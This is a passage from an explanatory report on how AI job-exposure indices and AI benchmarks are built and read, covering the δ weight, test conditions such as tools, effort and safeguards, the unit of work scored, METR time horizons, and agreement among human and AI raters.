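These choices change which workers the index counts, as well as how many. Compared with the 2023 labels, the calibrated index with context lowers the score for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21 and raises the score for paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7 to 0.5 per cent, while among the highest-paid fifth it rises from 34.2 to 38.4 per cent. A retraining programme that used the new index would spend more of its money on well-paid people.

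The largest differences came from δ, the credit for tasks that need further software or image capabilities. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of workers in occupations above 0.5, in millions, for five values:

| Weight δ | GPT-4's 2023 labels | 2026 index, uncalibrated | 2026 index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
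| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

(Both versions of the 2026 index in this table use context.)

With the 2023 labels, the count rises more than thirteenfold between the first row and the last, even though the task ratings stay the same. With the calibrated index, it rises about fivefold. The 2023 labels are more sensitive because GPT-4 put 41 per cent of tasks in the classes that δ affects, whereas the seven newer models, which were given context, put 12 to 24 per cent there.

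Some of the thirteenfold rise comes from the cut-off. Take an occupation that spends 20 per cent of its time on E1 tasks, 50 per cent on E2 tasks and 30 per cent on E0 tasks:

score = 0.2 + 0.5δ

The occupation's score rises smoothly from 0.2 to 0.7 as δ goes from 0 to 1, but its entire workforce enters the count when δ passes 0.6. The average score across all workers has no such jumps, though it still depends heavily on δ, which someone has to choose. Over the same range of δ, the average rises from 0.146 to 0.557 for the 2023 labels, a little under fourfold, and doubles for the calibrated index.

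The same two sets of labels can suggest that exposure has risen or fallen since 2023, depending on the weight. The newer, calibrated index counts more exposed workers than the 2023 labels at a weight of 0 or 0.25, and fewer at 0.5 or above.

### Whether data could settle the weight

Mouchel and colleagues call the weight "a choice that no data can settle" because it expresses how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today. Two analysts could agree on which tasks need new software and whether anyone has written it, but still disagree about whether those tasks should count fully, by half or not at all, because they disagree about what the index is for.

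Choosing the weight that best matches how people use AI doesn't work for a measure of capability. The reported correlation with Claude use across occupations is highest at a weight of 0.5 for the 2023 labels, 0.25 for the calibrated index and 0 for the uncalibrated one. Each set of labels would therefore get a different weight, and each weight would be right only for predicting use of a single company's product.

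So the argument holds for an index of present exposure. It doesn't hold for a forecast with a date. Suppose an analyst claims that by a certain year, AI will directly speed up some of the tasks that now need further software. Then the weight has a factual meaning:

share directly exposed by the date = share E1 now + q × share E2 now

Here q is the fraction of today's E2 tasks that will have become E1 by the forecast date. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the other classes don't change. In the 2023 human labels, 15 per cent of tasks were E1 and another 32 per cent were E2 or E3. If q is a half, the forecast is 31 per cent. Anyone can check whether q was a half by rating or testing the tasks again on that date.

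The 2023 rubric listed fetching current facts from the internet as an example of further software, but by 2026 it was an ordinary feature of the system that raters had to imagine. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, argued that old exposure scores are "dated measurements of a moving capability frontier".

*Who Counts as Exposed?* also allows a rough check. Of the 7,641 occupation-task pairs that GPT-4 labelled E2 in 2023, the calibrated index now puts 18.0 per cent in E1 and 41.2 per cent in E0. The other 40.8 per cent still need further software or image capabilities. A weight of one half on E2 looks much too high if it is read as a forecast for 2026.

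But the raters and the rubric changed along with the technology. Of the tasks that GPT-4 labelled E1 in 2023, only 35.3 per cent are still E1 in the new index, and 21.2 per cent are now E0. AI systems have not become worse at these tasks since 2023, so the new labels must be stricter. If the new index also identifies only 35.3 per cent of the tasks that have newly become E1, the true value of q would be 18.0 / 35.3, or about 51 per cent, almost exactly the original weight of one half. This correction is too crude to rely on, since nobody knows whether the labels are equally strict for both groups of tasks, but it shows that we can't use the 18 per cent figure to refute the original weight. A proper check would apply one rubric at both dates, and preferably also run the systems on a sample of the tasks.

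Even with a perfect forecast, someone still has to choose the date, but after that the rest is a question of fact. Planning a five-year retraining programme requires q for five years from now, while describing what today's systems can do without further software requires a weight of zero.

### The same problem in AI tests

Testers of AI systems face a similar choice every time they set up a test. A model with web access is a different system from the same model without it, much as E2 differs from E1. But testers can connect the extra software and measure the difference instead of having to imagine it.

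Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, and that the inference depends on assumptions which testers rarely state. In simplified form, they write a model's result on a question as

observed result = capability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Tests designed for people usually treat everything except capability as random error, which averages out over enough questions. With AI systems, the wording, settings and context can shift results in a consistent direction, so adding questions doesn't remove the error. Jo and Wilson propose a card on which testers would document and justify their assumptions.

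Their equation treats these effects as distortions of one underlying capability. That is reasonable for odd wording in a question, but less so for tools and budgets. Someone who will use a model with a search engine wants to know how well it does with one, so the claim should include that condition.

Anthropic's tests from June 2026 show how much such conditions can matter. R&D World (2026) compiled results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If they detect a suspicious request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. The figures on effort come from a summary of the *System Card* by the company Digital Applied (2026).

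| What changed | Test | Scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 expert-level questions | 59.0 without, 64.5 with |
| Number of agents | BrowseComp, finding obscure facts online | 88.0 with one, 93.3 with several |
| Effort, or how much computation the model spends | FrontierCode Diamond, hard programming tasks | about 11.5 at low, 30.9 at maximum |
| Safeguards | Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks done by typing commands | 88.0 as Mythos 5, 84.3 as Fable 5 |

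Tools also changed the comparison between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, Mythos 5 beat its predecessor, Mythos Preview, by 59.0 to 56.8 per cent without tools, but the two practically tied with tools, at 64.5 per cent for Mythos 5 and 64.7 for Mythos Preview. According to a summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, "with tools" meant that Mythos Preview could search the web, run code and use up to three million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The testers also blocked websites known to discuss the exam.

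Effort produces the largest change in the table. The programming score at maximum effort is nearly three times the score at low effort, so the claim that the model "solves 31 per cent of hard programming tasks" is true only for someone willing to pay for maximum effort. Effort made little difference to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored near 5 or 6 per cent at every level, so a test at low effort would have hidden most of the difference between the two models.

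Safeguards lowered the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 3.7 percentage points. On a later test of scientific work, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.6 per cent for the version with safeguards and 75.3 for the version with fewer. We can't infer much from either gap about dangerous tasks, which the safeguards are meant to block. For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic lists only the results of Mythos 5.2, even though the column is headed Fable 5.2. The 76.3 per cent on one of these tests, CyScenarioBench, helps us judge what approved customers could do with the model, or what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards, but it doesn't measure the performance an ordinary subscriber gets.

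Testers also have to decide how to mark a refusal. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top in outside organisations' tests when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused. It ranked significantly lower when testers counted refusals as failures. Either method is defensible, depending on whether the score is meant to measure the service a customer receives or what Fable does by itself.

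The number of attempts matters most when a single success is enough. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. This result supports saying that the model can carry out the whole attack, that it usually fails to, or that it completes about two thirds of the steps on average.

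An attacker who can keep trying without being noticed needs only one success. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97

A firm that wants its invoices prepared correctly has the opposite concern. A system that gets each invoice right 90 per cent of the time has only a 35 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35).

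The model's name isn't precise enough either. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. That difference could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before.

Developers tend to describe human help more loosely than any other condition. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, "with only high-level human input", trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was a hundredth of its size. That input could have been an instruction like "make it smaller", in which case the AI deserves almost all the credit, or a scientist's advice about which of five approaches to drop, which might have saved weeks. A log of what people told the system, and when, would let readers judge how much the help mattered.

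### A sentence to fill in

A claim that states all of this fits into two sentences:

> In [month and year], [system and version], with [tools], [time and money per attempt], [number of attempts], [human help] and [safeguards], achieved [result] on [task, source of the cases and method of marking]. We therefore claim that [one of the five claims, with a date if it concerns the future].

Here it is filled in well, for an invented invoicing system:

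> In October 2026, version 3.1 of the system prepared 83 of 100 invoices correctly. It had read access to a copy of the firm's accounts and was allowed ten minutes, one dollar and one attempt per invoice, with no human help and its usual safeguards on. We drew the cases at random from last year's files, and the head clerk checked each result against the accounts. We therefore claim that the system can do this task under these conditions.

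And here it is filled in badly, from the same test:

> In 2026, AI with suitable tools and support scored 83 per cent on bookkeeping. We therefore claim that 83 per cent of bookkeepers' work is at risk.

The bad version presents the share of invoices without a mistake as a share of an occupation. The firm would still have to pay someone to check all 100 invoices to find the 17 wrong ones.

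## Choosing the unit: tasks, projects or whole jobs

Anyone who designs a test or an exposure index has to decide how large a piece of work to score. A single invoice is easy to mark, and testers can repeat the test hundreds of times. However, a clerk also has to find the invoices that are wrong, and a test made up of single invoices leaves that out. A whole job is closer to what employers and governments want to know about, but it is much harder to test.

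### What task lists and job labels miss

Suppose the clerk also closes the firm's accounts every month. A task list would include recording receipts and matching payments to invoices, but probably not remembering that one customer always settles two invoices with a single transfer, or noticing that a supplier has billed the firm twice. The clerk also hands the figures to an accountant in a usable form, and has to explain them if the tax office asks a year later.

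Cutting the work into tasks removes most of this, because whoever writes the test has already decided what needs doing, gathered the documents and defined a correct answer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recently tried giving models work that nobody had prepared in this way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it asked them to design new evaluations for its own researchers to score, and the researchers found none useful. The same models do much better on programming tasks, where somebody else has chosen the problem.

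Judging a whole job at once hides partial automation. If machines could do two of a clerk's ten tasks one year and nine the next, the Oxford label would be 0 in both years. Epoch AI points out that technology has dramatically changed the tasks of secretaries and software engineers without automating either occupation.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a study of computer vision, identifies only two tasks that such software could take on for zoologists, but these account for 13 per cent of their working time. Full automation isn't worthwhile, because the software costs too much to develop and a person still has to interpret the results. The study therefore predicts only partial automation for zoologists, which a yes-or-no label for the occupation would miss.

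### Twenty steps at 95 per cent

We can infer little about success on the whole from success on separate tasks unless we also know how the failures relate to each other. Suppose closing the accounts takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and an AI system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time.

| Assumption about failures | Calculation | Chance that the whole is right |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.95²⁰ | 36% |
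| They always coincide | 0.95 | 95% |
| Someone catches every failure, and the system retries once | (1 − 0.05²)²⁰ | 95% |
| Someone catches half of the failures, and the system retries once | (0.95 + 0.025 × 0.95)²⁰ | 59% |

Failures are independent if they resemble random typing errors, which can happen at any step in any month. They happen together if they have a common cause, such as the bank changing its file format to one the system can't read. Every step may then go wrong that month, while in other months everything works.

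The calculation for retries assumes that the second attempt also has a 95 per cent chance of success, whatever went wrong the first time. That is too high for a system that misreads the same handwriting twice. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to find the failures. On average only one of the 20 steps fails, so repeating it takes little work, but somebody has to check all 20 to find it, which takes an hour and 40 minutes at five minutes a check. Programmers can often write automatic tests that catch errors with almost no further effort, but it would be hard to write one that checks whether the clerk should have phoned a supplier.

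The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from a poor overall result. A system that closes the accounts correctly in 36 per cent of months might be bad at bookkeeping, or it might be good at every step but have no one to check its work. These two systems would need very different improvements.

### Jobs with a bottleneck

In the chain calculation, each step is either right or wrong. Economists use a related model for work that can be done more or less well. Michael Kremer proposed it in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The qualities of the tasks multiply:

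value = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

V is the product's value when every task is done perfectly, and each q is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. Suppose a job has nine tasks at 0.99 and one at 0.5. The average quality is 0.94, but the product is worth only 46 per cent of V. Making the nine good tasks perfect would raise this to 50 per cent, whereas bringing the weak one up to 0.99 would raise it to 90 per cent. The weak task is a bottleneck, so improving the others adds little value until it improves too.

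Bottlenecks are tighter when one kind of work can't easily replace another. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has a parameter for this and compares cases in which workers can and can't move to the tasks that machines don't do. Imagine a firm where one clerk prepares invoices and another chases late payments. If AI takes over the preparation and the first clerk leaves, the firm can't chase any more payments than before. If the first clerk starts chasing payments too, the firm can handle about twice as many customers. The standard version of *GATE* assumes that people can switch tasks freely, which makes bottlenecks weaker than they would be if retraining took years.

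*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the order in which people do tasks. It describes a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. A firm could let AI do the three middle steps in one go and have the data scientist check only the report. That check takes about as long whether AI did all three steps or only drafted the report, so AI saves more time when the steps it can do are next to each other.

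To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose a job has five steps that each take a person 30 minutes. AI can do three of them at 95 per cent reliability, and each check of its work takes 10 minutes. If the three steps are adjacent, one check covers them all. The chance that all three are right is 86 per cent, and the job takes about 72 minutes after allowing for repeats. If they are the first, third and fifth steps, each needs its own check, and the job takes about 92 minutes. An index that counts exposed steps would give both jobs the same score of 60 per cent.

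A firm may even give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose the clerk could do the middle one of three steps in five minutes, with AI doing the other two. The firm would then need a 10-minute check before the clerk's step and another after the last step, for a total of 25 minutes. If AI does all three steps, the firm needs only the final 10-minute check. A rater who looks at the middle step alone would assign it to the clerk.

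Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in records of how people use Claude, combined with the 2023 exposure labels. Steps done with AI were next to each other far more often than expected by chance. When similar steps occurred in different workflows, people were more likely to use AI for a step if they also used it for the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, people used AI less in those where the exposed steps were scattered.

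O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so Demirer and colleagues had a language model put them in order. They checked the result against business processes documented by practitioners and event logs from real work, and found substantial agreement. The evidence is observational, so it can't show that the order of steps causes people to use AI, but it gives good reason to doubt that we can predict what happens to an occupation from only the share of its steps exposed to AI.

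Gans and Goldfarb (2026), whose work Demirer and colleagues discuss, also find that automation comes in jumps, but they attribute this to workers putting the time they save into their remaining tasks. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) applies the O-ring model to experiments. In that model, firms with good workers gain the most from hiring more good workers, so the mix of skills within one firm can differ from the mix in the population. A trial of AI in one department may therefore give a misleading picture of how AI affects inequality across an industry.

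### Separate deliverables and whole freelance projects

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 gave results so far apart that they could support very different views of AI at work. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. Each task requires a deliverable, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and includes the files needed to produce it. Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index from paid projects that freelancers had already completed, many of them in design, animation, architecture and audio.

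| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | one professional deliverable | one complete freelance project |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects |
| Human working time | about 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average, median 11.5 |
| Grading | professionals compare AI and human work without knowing which is which | graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's |
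| Best first result | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% accepted (Manus) |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |

GPT-5 took both tests, and its two scores differ by a factor of 23. The length of the work can explain some of this. The median freelance project takes about 1.64 times as long as the average GDPval task. If GPT-5's chance of success falls with length as it does in a chain of independent steps, its chance on a project of median length would be

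0.388^1.64 = 0.21

Half of the projects are no longer than that, so GPT-5 should have succeeded on at least 21 per cent of that half, or about 10 per cent of all projects. It succeeded on 1.7 per cent. On this rough estimate, length accounts for at most the drop from 39 to about 10 per cent, and the remaining factor of six must come from other differences between the tests.

GDPval differs from the test on freelance projects in several ways that could affect scores, and only one of them concerns the unit. Parts of a project have to fit together, so a set of architectural drawings can fail because the windows are in different places in two of them, even if each drawing is good. The other differences are unrelated to the unit. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce more easily than animations. The graders also answered different questions,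 and the AI systems had different tools. The published scores are not enough to separate these effects. A cleaner test would use the same freelance projects throughout, ask AI systems for each file separately and for the complete project, and have the same graders judge both.

Even whole projects leave out part of a freelancer's job. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and in the projects they kept, the freelancer and client had already agreed on what to make. GDPval leaves out more, because each task has a detailed written brief and allows only one attempt. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from the briefs, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it had trouble working out what the task required.

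OpenAI reported that later models raised the GDPval score to 70.9 per cent (GPT-5.2, December 2025) and then 83.0 per cent (GPT-5.4, March 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.75 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence of what agents can do at the end of 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on real work from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

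### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR puts tasks of different sizes on one scale according to how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so an AI system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes or run for a whole day without finishing.

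METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

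Here t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR put h at 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, and *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gives the model's 80 per cent horizon as 25 minutes. Together, these imply that k is about 0.815. With that value, GPT-5 would complete about 26 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and its 99 per cent horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure them accurately.

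If each task were a chain of independent steps, the same 50 per cent horizon would imply an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes and a 9 per cent success rate on eight-hour tasks. GPT-5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than the chain model predicts, and more successful on long ones. This is probably partly because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

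This pattern also makes retrying less useful. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, which gives it a success rate of 50 per cent overall. If someone catches every failure and lets it try again once, the rate rises to 58 per cent. It would rise to 75 per cent if failures were independent. For the tasks on which GPT-5 always fails, the user needs a different system or a person.

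The latest horizons are far longer. METR measured a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

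METR warns against concluding from such a figure that AI can replace a week of somebody's job. The people it timed knew little about the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time. Most of the tasks are also "cleaner" than ordinary work, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and their scores fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

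Very long horizons have been hard to measure because the newest models failed too few of the available tasks. In January 2026, METR noted that this was still true of its enlarged task set, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tasks added in November address this problem, but the lengths of some are estimates of how long people would take.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, looked at errors in the human times.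 A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better supported than any single horizon.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that companies have published about their own work. Naam estimates that, at 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. The direction of the gap is consistent with METR's warning about messy work. The exact ratios are less reliable, because Naam derived the METR figures from a different index and the companies' figures cover tasks that staff chose to give to AI.

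### What an average over task types hides

AI agents' success rates can vary a lot within one kind of employer. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents completed, without further human help, research tasks that OpenAI staff had delegated to them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

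EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, and 25 per cent of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. These figures cover 1 August to 18 October, and the article gives no task length for them, so the 46 per cent is not simply their average.

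An invented example shows why the mix of tasks still matters. If a team delegated only these two types of task, and 39 per cent of the tasks were monitoring, agents would succeed 46 per cent of the time overall. If the team then raised the share of monitoring to 60 per cent, the success rate would rise to 57 per cent with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October, so the doubling from 23 to 46 per cent may reflect better choices about what to delegate as well as better agents.

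Someone who manages training runs should use the 79 per cent, and someone who runs the servers should use the 25 per cent. The 46 per cent is useful to neither of them. It also isn't an estimate of the share of research that AI can do, because it leaves out the tasks that nobody delegated.

Anthropic measures something closer to that share. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, weighted by how long the work would take people. Claude counts as leading if it completes most of a task from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. Because OpenAI's 46 per cent is a success rate on selected tasks, not a share of all work, it does not show that OpenAI has automated more of its research than Anthropic.

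A count of successes can also leave out human help. The Rundown AI reported that, in OpenAI's September data, people had helped with more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. A manager can count these as successes when checking whether the work got done, but not when working out how many people it still needs.

### When firms redraw the tasks

A more basic objection to all these measurements is that a task list describes how people divide work today, and firms will divide it differently once they have AI. For example, a test of whether AI can match payments to invoices is of little use if firms start sending invoices that customers' software pays and records automatically.

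Demirer and colleagues build this into their model by distinguishing two periods. In the short run, a firm keeps its jobs as they are and decides which steps to give to AI. In the long run, it can also decide which steps belong to the same job. Broad jobs need people with more skills, who are paid more, while narrow jobs require more hand-overs between people. AI may make jobs broader by taking over the difficult parts of several tasks, so that one person can do them all, or narrower by making hand-overs easier. The model does not predict which effect will be larger.

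The objection is strong against long-term forecasts. Frey and Osborne had raised it with their examples of lamplighters and tractors, and it applies to the 9 per cent estimate as much as to the 47 per cent one. It is weaker against claims about the present. If a system can't match payments to invoices today, a firm that needs this done today can't rely on it, even if firms organise their accounts differently by 2035.

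Describing a unit by its result rather than its steps makes it somewhat less likely to go out of date. "Customers have paid the right amount by the end of the month" remains a sensible test after a firm changes its software, whereas "the clerk enters the payment in column F" does not. Testing the result also allows an AI system to use a method that no clerk would. Whole projects are therefore a better unit than tasks for claims about the next few years, although even results can go out of date if customers start paying in an entirely different way.

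### Choosing the unit from the claim

The unit should be the smallest piece of work whose success would make the claim true. For the firm with the clerk, that gives different units for different claims:

| Claim | Unit to test | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves the clerk time on invoices | one invoice, including the clerk's checks and corrections | less working time in total, at the same quality |
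| The firm can hand over its monthly accounts | one complete month, from raw documents to finished accounts | the accountant accepts them without redoing any part |
| The firm can manage without the clerk | the whole job for several months, including requests nobody planned for | the work gets done, and no colleague has quietly taken it over |

Larger units are expensive to test, and a firm can't test a whole job a thousand times. A practical compromise is to test many single steps and a few complete runs. With 20 steps at 95 per cent each, the success rate for complete runs could be anywhere from 36 to 95 per cent. If 12 of 20 complete runs succeed, the estimate is 60 per cent, with a margin of about 20 points either way. That rough estimate is far more useful for deciding whether to hand over the accounts than the precise 95 per cent for single steps.

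## Who judges, and how their answers are scored

The count of 12 successes in those 20 runs depends on who checks them. A checker's label is a measurement that can be wrong in either direction. One accountant might accept a month in which the firm paid a supplier twice, because the totals balance. Another might reject a correct month because the usual headings are missing.

For yes-or-no labels, two numbers describe the error:

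share labelled yes = s × T + f × (1 − T)

Here T is the true share, s is the fraction of true cases the raters recognise, and f is the fraction of false cases they label yes by mistake. Suppose machines could do 30 per cent of occupations. Raters who recognise 95 per cent of these, but also say yes to 20 per cent of the others, will report 42.5 per cent. More cautious raters, who recognise 70 per cent and wrongly say yes to 5 per cent, will report 24.5 per cent. Labelling more occupations won't bring either group's estimate closer to 30 per cent.

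### Machine-learning researchers and confident cases

Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers, rather than workers such as bookkeepers or nurses, to label the 70 occupations. Researchers know what software can do, but they learn about the work from a written description, which leaves out problems such as a supplier who bills twice. That tends to raise f. They labelled accountants as fully automatable, which looks like an error of this kind. People who do the work know the missing steps, but they may not have seen the latest systems and may not want to say that their job can be automated, which tends to lower s. Because only researchers gave labels, nobody can estimate how biased the 2013 labels are.

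The raters also labelled only the occupations they felt sure about, which probably prevented some careless mistakes. But people with the same training can be confident about the same wrong answer, and leaving out the doubtful cases hides disagreement between them.

These confident labels included the one for waiters, where Osborne and Frey later preferred the classifier's answer to the experts'. If Osborne and Frey were right, the experts had been confident but wrong about waiters.

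If some labels contain random mistakes, a model that overrules them by drawing on similar occupations may be correcting them. But in the same article Osborne and Frey judge rival models by how well they predict the experts' labels, which counts every such correction as a mistake. To distinguish corrections from the model's own mistakes, they needed outside evidence on every disagreement, not just on waiters.

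### The same rubric with different AI raters

Many researchers now use language models as raters. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three newer models identical tasks and the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the models were ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, and the comparison also included the original GPT-4 labels.

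Average exposure ranged from 14 to 51 per cent, depending on the rater, and agreement was as low as 57 per cent. One model put 3 per cent of occupations at high risk and another put 51 per cent there. Accountants were highly exposed according to Claude 4.5 but much less so according to Gemini 2.5. (Yin's column for the research site IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), describes the 14 to 51 per cent as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". The study's abstract refers to mean exposure, so the average is the safer reading.)

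Yin and her co-authors then used the scores to study employment. At county level, one rater's scores gave a statistically significant negative estimate, while another's gave a positive estimate that was not significant. The positive estimate is compatible with no effect, so the column overstates the conflict when it says that one model predicted job losses and the other job gains. The disagreement is still serious, because a researcher using the first rater would have reported that AI exposure is associated with job losses, while a researcher using the second would have found no significant relationship.

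For individual workers, the largest estimate from any rater's scores was 2.4 times the size of the smallest. Some of that difference may arise because raters used the scale differently. If one rater's scores are all half as large as another's, the estimated effect per point is twice as large for the first rater, even though both sets of scores describe the same relationship.

Yin also told Northwestern that the models' rankings of jobs "barely correlate", but the correlations in a later paper are high. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (Ogut and Yin, 2026) uses scores from the same four models for 682 occupations, and every pair of models had a correlation between 0.88 and 0.93. Yin may have been referring to a narrower score, such as direct exposure alone. For overall exposure by occupation, the published correlations are better evidence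 than a remark in an interview.

AI raters do not always differ so much in their average scores. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models rated 17,951 pairs of occupation and task, and their average scores by occupation were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. The rubric was designed for a different question, what AI could learn through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and it has a separate step for ruling out physically infeasible tasks. Settling the obvious cases first may leave raters less room to differ, although this study also used different models.

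### What 57 per cent agreement means

The percentage of items on which two raters agree is simple to understand, but it is easy to misread. In the invented example below, there are two pairs of raters, and each rater has labelled 100 tasks as exposed or not exposed.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say exposed | 11 | 0 |
| Only the first says exposed | 40 | 5 |
| Only the second says exposed | 3 | 5 |
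| Neither says exposed | 46 | 90 |
| Agreement | 57% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 49% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.15 | −0.05 |

Pair B agrees on 90 per cent of the tasks, but the two raters never pick the same task as exposed. They agree so often only because both nearly always say no. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

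Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if each rater kept their number of yeses but assigned them to tasks at random. In pair A, the first rater says yes to 51 tasks and the second to 14, so chance agreement is 0.51 × 0.14 + 0.49 × 0.86, or about 0.49. Kappa is then (0.57 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.15.

Despite their low agreement, the raters in pair A differ mainly in how strict they are. The first rated 51 tasks as exposed and the second rated 14, of which 11 were also on the first's list. Even if all 14 had been on that list, the two raters would have agreed on only 63 tasks.

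Like the AUC in the Oxford study, a correlation doesn't measure differences in how strictly raters score. Two raters have a perfect correlation of 1 even if one gives every task exactly half the other's score. A correlation is enough for deciding which jobs to study first, but a headline number of exposed jobs also requires the raters to agree on the level of the scores.

### Nine raters on British jobs

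Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models from three companies rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of occupations, or 1,100 combinations. They lowered the time-saving threshold from a half to a quarter and asked the models for the probability of each of the four exposure classes instead of a single class. They then scored each job by weighting the activities according to how important British workers had said each activity was in their own work.

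The average score ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, depending on the rater. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, so applying a cut-off turned a 1.6-fold difference into one of several hundredfold. The ranking of jobs varied much less between raters, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92.

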